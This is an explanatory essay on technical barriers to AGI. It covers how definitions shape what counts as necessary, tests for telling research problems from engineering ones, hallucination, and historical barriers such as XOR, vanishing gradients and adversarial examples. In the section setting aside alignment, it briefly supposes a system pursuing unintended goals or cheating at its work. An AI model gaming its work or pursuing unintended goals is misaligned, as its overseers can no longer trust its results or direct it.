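# Technical barriers to AGI and how to tell research problems from engineering problems

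## What is claimed when a problem is called a barrier to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive work a person can. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build one. Arguments about how close they are tend to focus on what current systems do badly or expensively, such as retaining long stretches of information, running on little energy, reasoning about unfamiliar problems and learning on the job. Writers on AI call these shortcomings barriers to AGI. *AGI Systems*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-learning engineering, calls them "showstoppers requiring sustained research investment rather than quick engineering fixes".

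Anyone who calls a problem a barrier to AGI makes two claims. The first is that AGI is impossible unless somebody solves the problem. The second is that no known method would solve it, however much money, data and computing power it was given.

Either claim can be true without the other. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, count hearing among the abilities AGI needs, and the leading models of the time fell short of people at it. They attribute the gap to low priority at the big companies, citing the much better voice models of a small startup, Sesame AI, and expect known techniques and better-labelled recordings to close most of it. So hearing is necessary but within reach of known methods. Matching the brain's energy efficiency may be out of reach of known methods but unnecessary. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and *AGI Systems* holds that incremental improvement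 will never bring computers close to that. Even if that is right, a machine that did everything a human mind does while drawing a megawatt would still be AGI by most definitions.

### How a language model learns, and when it stops

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. The network receives a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The training program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, adjusts the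 weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells George Musser that predicting text this well forces a network to learn considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Developers then train the network further, rewarding it for following instructions and for solving problems with checkable answers.

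After that the weights normally stay fixed. Nothing a user types changes them, which is why Khoja and Hiscott describe the models as "frozen". Developers freeze the weights partly for practical reasons. They test one set of weights and then serve it to millions of people, so a change that suited one user would reach everyone else untested. They also do it to avoid an unsolved technical problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier.

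A frozen model can take in new information only through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied and the model's own output. *AGI Systems* gives its size as 128,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words, and many newer models accept more. A model can learn, in a limited sense, from text in the window. Given three examples of an unfamiliar file format, it will usually produce a fourth correctly. This in-context learning lasts only as long as the examples stay in the window.

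To do a job that takes many steps, a model needs software around it, called a harness. The harness puts a goal into the context window, and the model writes an action, such as a command to open a file. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the window and runs the model again. A model run in this loop is called an agent. When the window fills up, the harness can replace old material with a summary, or store notes in a file and bring them back when needed.

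The harness around a model can matter as much as the weights. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, reports that the model scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. The same model scored 98.6% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. A shortcoming of the weights therefore need not be a shortcoming of the whole system, and anyone who names a barrier has to specify which of the two they mean.

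### How the definition of AGI settles what is necessary

Whether AGI needs a given ability depends on how AGI is defined, and people's definitions differ by several years of progress. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that that year's language models were already general, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. If they are right, none of the shortcomings usually listed can be a barrier to AGI, because AGI has already existed alongside them. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), doubts that a single test will ever exist.

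*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% is AGI.

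| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

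These scores are old. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish them still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, used the same table. Newer models have long since overtaken the one that scored 57%, so that figure doesn't show how far AI is from AGI in December 2026.

Under this definition every missing point is a barrier, so even minor shortcomings count as necessary to fix. GPT-5 loses seven of the ten points available for speed, including one for moving a mouse pointer quickly. Hardly anyone would call slow pointer movement a major obstacle to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think all points matter equally either. They call long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on storage would suffer from a kind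 of amnesia.

A simple sum does not reflect that warning, because a zero on one ability lowers the total by only ten points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining the scores so that high scores on other abilities cannot make up for a very low one. With a geometric mean, for example, which multiplies the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5's single zero would bring its overall score to zero. Choosing how to combine the scores therefore means judging which abilities AGI can do without. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the weights, the method of combining scores and the conditions for testing memory are all left to discretion.

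The memory conditions matter most here. The storage tasks include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week. A frozen model with an empty context window fails both, but a harness that saves and retrieves notes could pass them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which one strength compensates for a weakness elsewhere. Their objection is partly practical. Filling long context windows is expensive, can overload the model's attention and, they argue, fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They also deny that looking facts up in a database can replace memory that grows out of experience. *AGI Systems* takes the opposite view of workarounds in general, treating systems assembled from specialised parts as the permanent form of AI and pointing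 out that the brain has specialised parts too. Experiments can test the practical objections, but the rest of the dispute depends on whether AGI has to work the way a person does or only has to get the same results.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Stored knowledge does not count under this definition, so a system that knows every textbook but learns new skills slowly is far from AGI, and the central barrier is slow or shallow learning. Joscha Bach, a researcher who promoted the idea of AGI before the companies took it up, holds a similar view. He tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than people and would have read far less.

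Whether this definition makes energy use a barrier depends on what "efficiently" means. ARC Prize's tests compare the number of moves a system makes before it works out an unfamiliar game with the median for people who completed it. They don't count electricity. ARC Prize also estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while its runs of GPT-6 Astra cost tens of thousands of dollars. This gap with the brain is a barrier by definition if efficiency includes energy, but irrelevant if efficiency refers only to experience. By 22 November 2026, the best listed score with the plainer harness had reached 81.2%, according to *Tycho* (2026), though ARC Prize does not accept even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

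A third kind of definition is based on work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, uses "AGI" in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) as shorthand for systems that could automate most cognitive labour. Because the definition requires only "most" such labour, a system that is poor at music could qualify. So could one that relies on notes for all its memory, provided it does the work. A limitation counts against a system if it stops the system from doing the work, and the eight limitations that UK AISI lists are largely of this kind.

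Even when AGI has been defined, experts can disagree about what it requires. Most of the people UK AISI interviewed expect further scaling of language models to be enough for AGI, but some of them still thought AGI impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after release. UK AISI says systems could be made more adaptable through larger or better-used context windows, or through quick adjustments to the weights. If changes to context windows are enough, AGI in this sense does not require continual learning. UK AISI's full report leaves open whether known methods will be enough, describing uncertainty over how much of further progress needs fundamental research and how much needs only more computing power.

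Cost matters when the definition of AGI requires AI to be cheaper than people. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than humans. Under their definitions, a system's energy use could make it too expensive to be Replacement AI, but it could still be AGI.

### The five barriers in *AGI Systems*

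*AGI Systems* requires AGI to match or exceed people across all domains of knowledge and reasoning. The chapter names five barriers to meeting this standard and attributes the list to discussions with unnamed researchers and engineers.

The first is memory and context. A model can process a whole book and still have no access to yesterday's conversation, and its stored records lack the organisation of human memory, in which a smell can bring back a childhood scene. The second is energy, for which the chapter's figures are inconsistent. The brain's advantage over digital hardware is six orders of magnitude in the main text but about 360 times in a note, and the numbers in that note, 5 × 10¹³ operations per watt for the brain and 2.8 × 10¹² for an Nvidia H100 chip, give a ratio of about 18. Such comparisons are approximate at best, according to the note, but a gap of 18 times would need very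 different remedies from a gap of a million, and only the larger gap makes it obvious that incremental improvement must fail.

On causal reasoning and planning, the chapter argues that models complete familiar patterns well but do much worse on anything new, because they lack internal models of how the world behaves, systematic search and a grasp of cause and effect. Its examples come from the period of GPT-4, and some are now out of date. For example, it expects models to do poorly at proving new theorems. In September 2026, according to AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says an internal model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it.

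The fourth barrier is grounding in physical experience. A language model has processed millions of sentences containing the word "cat" but has never touched a cat, and the chapter suggests that a system may need a body to understand ideas like "heavy" or "careful". The chapter considers the last barrier, alignment, the most critical. Alignment means making sure that an AGI pursues what people value instead of a crude stand-in, such as time spent watching videos.

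The chapter gives mixed answers on whether known methods could overcome these barriers. It warns that some may "demand conceptual innovations not yet imagined". But its main thesis is that AGI is more a problem of integration than of new algorithms, and it explains how specialised components would make each of the five barriers more manageable. If that is correct, "showstopper" is too strong a word for most of them.

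Of the five, the sections below cover only context, energy and reasoning. They leave out alignment because none of the three definitions above requires good values. A system could match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities and still pursue goals its developers never intended, so alignment is necessary for building AGI safely but not for building it at all. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since a system that cheats at its work also does the work badly. The sections leave out grounding because the definitions concern cognitive work. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six physical or sensory abilities, including touch and smell, so lacking a body would matter only if it held back the reasoning itself, and the chapter only suggests that it might.

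The fourth barrier on the list is continual learning. *AGI Systems* calls continuous learning a defining characteristic of AGI but doesn't list it as a separate barrier, and it treats turning experience into lasting knowledge as part of memory. But a system can keep a record of its experience without improving from it. A trainee accountant who writes down every correction has a complete record of her mistakes, but she may make just as many on an unfamiliar set of accounts next month. External notes can give a frozen model such a record, but it is much less clear whether they can also help it improve, which is the reason to test memory and improvement separately.

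## How to tell a research problem from an engineering problem

A showstopper has to be a research problem, which needs a new idea, and not an engineering problem, which known methods would solve given enough money, data, computing power or care. Nobody can check directly which kind a problem is, because that would mean trying every known method at full scale. Five questions give indirect evidence:

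1. Has anyone proved that a solution is impossible, and if so, for which systems and under what assumptions?
2. Do scores rise as developers add scale or effort, and is the slope steep enough to reach the target?
3. Is there a known recipe that lacks only money, data or time?
4. Can the whole system work around a weakness of the model?
5. Does the human brain show that no law of nature forbids a solution?

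An impossibility proof is the strongest evidence on this list, but also the easiest to misapply. Each proof covers a defined class of systems, and engineers can often build something outside that class. Some proofs also depend on an unproved assumption, as conditional lower bounds do. A proof establishes a barrier to AGI only if it covers everything anyone might build, rests on secure assumptions and rules out something AGI needs. The absence of an impossibility proof means very little, since most unsolved problems have none.

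A problem looks like engineering if scores rise as developers add computing power and the trend reaches the target at an affordable cost. A flat trend suggests a missing idea, though it can also mean that the test is too hard to show early progress. A rising trend can mislead too, because it may level off short of the target or come from something other than scale, such as the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Results from older models may not hold for newer ones. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. They classed 44% as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) reports that the median comparative study of language models tests models released 474 days before the study was published.

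A known method is better evidence than a trend of improving results that a problem is engineering, because it gives a reason to expect more effort to work. The clearest case is a method that one company already uses and its rivals don't. If researchers can't name anything they would do with ten times the budget, the problem is probably a research problem. But a method that works on a small system may fail on a large one, or may raise a test score without giving the system the ability the test is meant to measure.

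According to *AGI Systems*, the deciding question for engineers facing a gap in a model's abilities is whether they can work around it with specialised components or have to change the model itself. Its example is GPT-4, whose accuracy at writing code rose from 48% to 89% when the system around it could run the code, check its syntax and test it. If a workaround succeeds, the weakness doesn't have to be fixed in the model's weights, though a workaround that succeeds in an hour-long test can still break down over a month. A failed workaround doesn't show whether the problem is research or engineering, because changing the model might take a new idea or just more training.

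Asking whether a brain can already do something is the weakest test, because most definitions of AGI set the target at what people can do, so the answer is yes for almost anything AGI needs. A yes shows only that a solution is physically possible, not that anyone knows how to build one. Finding that people can't do something is more informative, because it means human-level AGI can do without it.

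The brain can even be evidence that a problem is a research problem. The discussion of *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, an essay on brain-like AGI, includes a rough estimate that a human lifetime of thought takes 3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $200,000 on current hardware. *AGI Systems* gives a similar biological estimate of 6.3 × 10²³ for AGI. These numbers leave out whatever evolution built in beforehand. But if they are roughly right, companies have long been able to afford the computation but still lack the method.

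### Three sizes of advance

Khoja and Hiscott divide AI advances into three sizes. "Business-as-usual" research and engineering produces incremental improvements. A standard breakthrough is an idea on the scale of the first reasoning models, introduced by OpenAI in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as did pretrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Business-as-usual work corresponds roughly to engineering problems, and the two larger sizes to research problems.

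In October 2025 they applied this scale to the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. They expected ordinary work to close every gap except continual learning. Their evidence on speed was that models were getting faster and cheaper each year at any given level of performance. On hearing and hallucination, they noted that some other companies' models already did much better than OpenAI's.

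Khoja and Hiscott concluded that models' remaining failures on reasoning tests came mostly from perception. Models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual pattern test, but the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the same problems as text. Enlarging the puzzles in ARC-AGI, an earlier ARC Prize test, lowered scores sharply, although the logic stayed the same. The argument is persuasive, but it makes their verdict on reasoning depend on their verdict on vision.

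The evidence on vision came largely from SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. On part of it, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. If scores kept rising at that rate, they would reach the human average in about ten more months. The pattern was similar for visual working memory. On MindCube, which tests memory for spatial layouts, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, still below the human average.

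Two data points aren't enough to tell whether progress is steady, and it may slow if the questions a model still fails are the hardest ones. Both comparisons also start before the first reasoning models and end after them, so the slope includes the effect of what Khoja and Hiscott's scale counts as a standard breakthrough. It doesn't measure how fast ordinary work would go without one.

Khoja and Hiscott's evidence is weakest on world modelling, an intuitive grasp of how physical things behave. IntPhys 2 tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically plausible, and the best models did only slightly better than chance. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that this ability may need more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress improves many abilities at once, so a large gain from ordinary work wouldn't surprise them. Such a gain is possible,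 but fast progress on SPACE is evidence about IntPhys 2 only if both tests depend on the same skill, and nobody had shown that they do.

They judged that continual learning needs a breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift. The big companies were working on it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw many promising ideas close to existing ones, such as updating a model's weights while it reads. These are good reasons to expect a serious search but weak evidence about how big a breakthrough is needed, particularly as Amodei's company sells these models.

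Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. No model can pass 95% while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, so his forecast implies that the breakthrough in memory is at least as likely by those dates.

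### When there is no trend to extend

In *Continual Learning*, Henning (2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same scores. Most forecasts of AI progress extrapolate a trend, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term storage, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Henning argues that if AGI needs this ability and nobody understands how to produce it, any confident timeline for AGI is an illusion. Better storage alone wouldn't solve the problem. An earlier design, the Neural Turing Machine, showed that a network can learn to read and write an external memory, but that is not continual learning.

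Henning is right that these scores contain no trend. But a zero may partly reflect the test, because pass-or-fail scoring doesn't record progress short of a pass, and a test that forbids notes doesn't measure improvements in note-taking.

A capability may arrive soon even if nobody can forecast when. In 2023, GPT-4 scored zero out of ten on on-the-spot reasoning. Someone making Henning's argument about reasoning that year would have been right that there was no curve to extrapolate, but this did not imply a long wait, since GPT-5 scored seven out of ten in 2025.

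Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026, estimates the wait for a major advance using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If T years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of waiting more than another t years is T/(T + t). The transformer appeared nine years before the post, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

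The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next transformer-sized advance, so it supports neither complacency nor a short deadline. It also uses no information about AI except a date, and the next big advance might not help with continual learning.

### Hallucination as a worked example

A language model hallucinates when it states a plausible falsehood as fact. Researchers have proved that hallucination is inevitable, but the best models have since begun to hallucinate much less, so it is a good case for trying out the five tests.

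Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. They start with any family of models that a computer could list one by one, and list all possible questions beside them. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, and a small change to the construction makes each of them wrong on infinitely many.

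The theorem covers anything a computer can compute, which is too broad to make it a barrier to AGI. If the brain's workings are computable, the theorem applies to people too. Its proof constructs the "correct answers" so that the models get them wrong, and these need not correspond to anything a person would ask. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove that enough good training data can still bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. For example, there are infinitely many questions over a million pages long, but nobody asks them. The second proof doesn't establish whether anyone could collect enough data.

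A more practical proof started with Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". It concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. In its simplest form the result is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

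Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements it could make. The term err_iiv is the model's error rate when it is used to classify statements as valid or false, on a mixture that is half valid and half false. A statement is classified as valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|. If a false statement is classified as valid, the model must be giving it a fair amount of probability. If valid statements are classified as false, most of the probability they should have had has gone to false statements. Either way, the model will sometimes produce false statements.

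For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. With a billion training examples, the corrections other than δ total only about one percentage point.

The remaining term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies in the text. Learning to predict text drives δ towards zero, but later training can raise it enough that the bound no longer forces the model to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up a fixed set of answers, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. So neither proof rules out an AGI that rarely hallucinates.

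The trend depends on what developers add. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of a model's unsuccessful responses that are wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers. Size alone does not lower this rate. *Bigger models are not the way*, a developer's blog post from June 2026, quotes a rate of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has less than half as many.

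The best results have nevertheless improved quickly. When GPT-5.5 led on accuracy, at 57%, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 17%. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, the highest accuracy is 79% and the lowest hallucination rate is 4%. A model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing to answer, so the rate needs careful reading. At one point the lowest rate listed, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. But some improvements are hard to explain by refusals. In 2023, 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake, and when Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, fakes were rare. Invented software package names and errors in specialist fields had diminished but not disappeared.

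There is also a recipe for reducing hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists largely because of scoring. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing was always the better strategy. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct answer gains one, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. They think the main obstacle is persuading the people who run influential benchmarks to change their scoring, which takes no scientific discovery. Improvements also seem to transfer between models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* reports that training methods similar to GPT-6 Astra's brought Astra's advances in factuality to two cheaper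 models.

Workarounds such as search, calculators and step-by-step reasoning help with some errors. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one. But a model that has learned to guess may still guess when its search finds nothing, and Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also applies to systems with search.

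People misremember things and bluff in exams, so human-level AGI can't require a hallucination rate of zero. People also learn, at least sometimes, to recognise when they don't know something.

The problem isn't solved, though, because the two best results belong to different models. Gemini 4 Carbon has the 4% hallucination rate, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of all questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly. Combining that accuracy with such a low hallucination rate may take only more of the same training, or it may take a new idea.

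There is no sharp line between research and engineering, because new ideas vary in size. Kalai and colleagues suggested stating the confidence threshold in the question, which is a new idea but a small one, since exams had long penalised wrong answers. The label can also change with time. Reasoning models were a breakthrough in 2024, and training one is now routine. The label also depends on the target. A method with a 1% chance of making a false statement may be good enough for a single answer, but over a hundred independent steps the chance of at least one false statement rises to 63%, which may be far too high.

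## How earlier predicted barriers turned out

Researchers have been naming barriers to machine intelligence since the 1960s, long enough to check some of their predictions. Of four well-known barriers, three have been overcome and one has remained since 2013.

### Perceptrons and the XOR problem

In 1957, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network with a single layer of adjustable weights. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, or 0 if not. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that it cannot do some very simple tasks.

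The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, a perceptron that computes XOR has to meet four conditions:

- inputs 0 and 0 give 0, so 0 ≤ t
- inputs 1 and 0 give 1, so w₁ > t
- inputs 0 and 1 give 1, so w₂ > t
- inputs 1 and 1 give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights can satisfy all the conditions, so more data or computing power can't help.

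A second layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if the inputs add up to more than 0.5, and another outputs 1 if they add up to more than 1.5. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result exceeds 0.5, which happens only when exactly one input is 1. Minsky and Papert knew that adding layers makes a network more powerful. But nobody had a good way to train the units in the middle, and the two guessed that multi-layer networks would be a dead end.

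Backpropagation supplied the training method. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. It works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how much each weight contributed to the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, 17 years after the book. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the core calculation in 1970, for tracking rounding errors, so the delay was probably due as much to lack of attention as to difficulty. The book had helped turn American funding agencies against neural networks.

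The theorem is still true. What failed was the guess about deeper networks, which no proof had supported.

### Vanishing gradients

Backpropagation created a new barrier in deeper networks. To find how a weight in an early layer affects the error, it multiplies together one factor for every layer in between. Many early networks used a smooth curve called the sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 0.25. If the weights are around 1, the training signal shrinks at least fourfold per layer. At most about a millionth of it is left after 10 layers and a trillionth after 20, so the early layers hardly learn. Factors above 1 make the signal grow instead. A factor of 1.5 per layer multiplies it by over 600 million across 50 layers.

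The problem was severe in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, because a 100-word passage makes them act like a 100-layer network. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in 1991. More computing power did not solve it, since using that power to train a deeper network only added factors to the product.

In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with a protected memory cell. In its later standard form, the cell's content c at step t is:

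c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

Here g is new information, and the "gates" i and f are numbers between 0 and 1. The gate i controls how much new information enters, and f controls how much old content stays. Along the direct path through the cell, each step multiplies the signal by f. If f is 0.99, 37% of the signal remains after 100 steps, whereas a factor of 0.25 would leave practically nothing.

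Kaiming He and colleagues did something similar for networks with many layers in 2015, when they introduced residual connections in networks of up to 152 layers. Each block of layers adds its result F(x) to its input x instead of passing on F(x) alone, so the factor becomes 1 + F′(x), which stays near 1 when F′(x) is small. Both fixes were new ideas, though short to write down, and they came six and 24 years after Hochreiter's analysis.

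Unstable gradients have since become a routine engineering problem. Developers now have several remedies, such as better starting weights and steps that rescale the numbers passing between layers. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) lists unstable gradients among the problems that still occur as models grow, and training with its version of GPT-3's recipe produced sudden spikes.

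### The Winograd schemas

Common sense is harder to define than XOR, so researchers needed a test to stand in for it. In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. In its best-known question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Each pair of sentences differs by only a word or two, and the test uses one of the pair at random, so a system that relied only on the shared wording would be right half the time. The rules also excluded questions that word associations could answer, such as whether a racecar or a school bus was going "fast".

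The pronoun questions in the Winograd Schema Challenge seemed to require knowledge of sizes, containers and human motives, which put them far beyond the technology of the time, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). At a contest in 2016, no system did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result, 57.1%, to 2018. Scores reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. The winning systems were transformers trained first on large amounts of general text and then on similar pronoun questions. The barrier lasted nine years, and nearly all the progress came in the last two. Anyone extrapolating from the scores in 2017 would have expected it to last much longer.

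Passing the test did not settle whether machines had common sense. Vid Kocijan and his co-authors, including Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped develop the test, conclude that solving its schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever brute-force tricks without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, predicted that a smart graduate student could beat the test, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

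One weakness was that the rule against word associations never specified which body of text to count them in. A model trained on a large share of the web may pick up associations too weak for a person to notice. But this criticism applies to the systems of 2019 and doesn't show that models in 2026 lack common sense.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. An altered image usually looks unchanged to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and said they did not deeply understand how common such images were.

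In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the way networks sum their inputs. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n input values, and an attacker shifts each value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum. If the average size of a weight is m, the sum rises by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 4/255 is hard to see, but it raises the sum by about 2,360 times the average size of a weight.

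This explanation suggested a remedy called adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. Researchers often measure the results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Ordinary networks classify nearly all the photographs correctly but can score zero under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 74% accuracy under attack, three points above the previous record.

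They also tested whether scaling up would be enough to reach human performance. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve implied that getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Their record-setting model had used a little over 10²¹. Scores were rising with scale, but far too slowly, so they concluded that the field needed better algorithms and network designs.

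Their study also found a fault in the benchmark. In a small experiment, people scored only about 90% on the altered images, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. A perfect score would therefore require a model to do better than people.

The problem remained unsolved in March 2026, when Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli wrote in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks were nowhere near as robust as human vision, and proposed a geometric reason. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the images that a standard network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060. These images fill so much of the space of possible images that a small change can turn almost any picture into one of them. Across 18 networks, this number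 was lower for the more robust ones, but even the best had about 250. The correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, and nobody has yet shown how to bring the number down to 20.

Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The robust CIFAR-10 networks tested in *VanillaBench* (2026) scored 82–94% on these images, compared with 99.44% for an ordinary network. Under attack, the robust networks scored 27–64%.

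Robust networks also don't necessarily classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images for which pairs of robust networks gave different answers with high confidence, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four networks used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time, but the design guarantees this, because exactly one network in each pair matches each person's choice. A fairer comparison uses 17 robust networks that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

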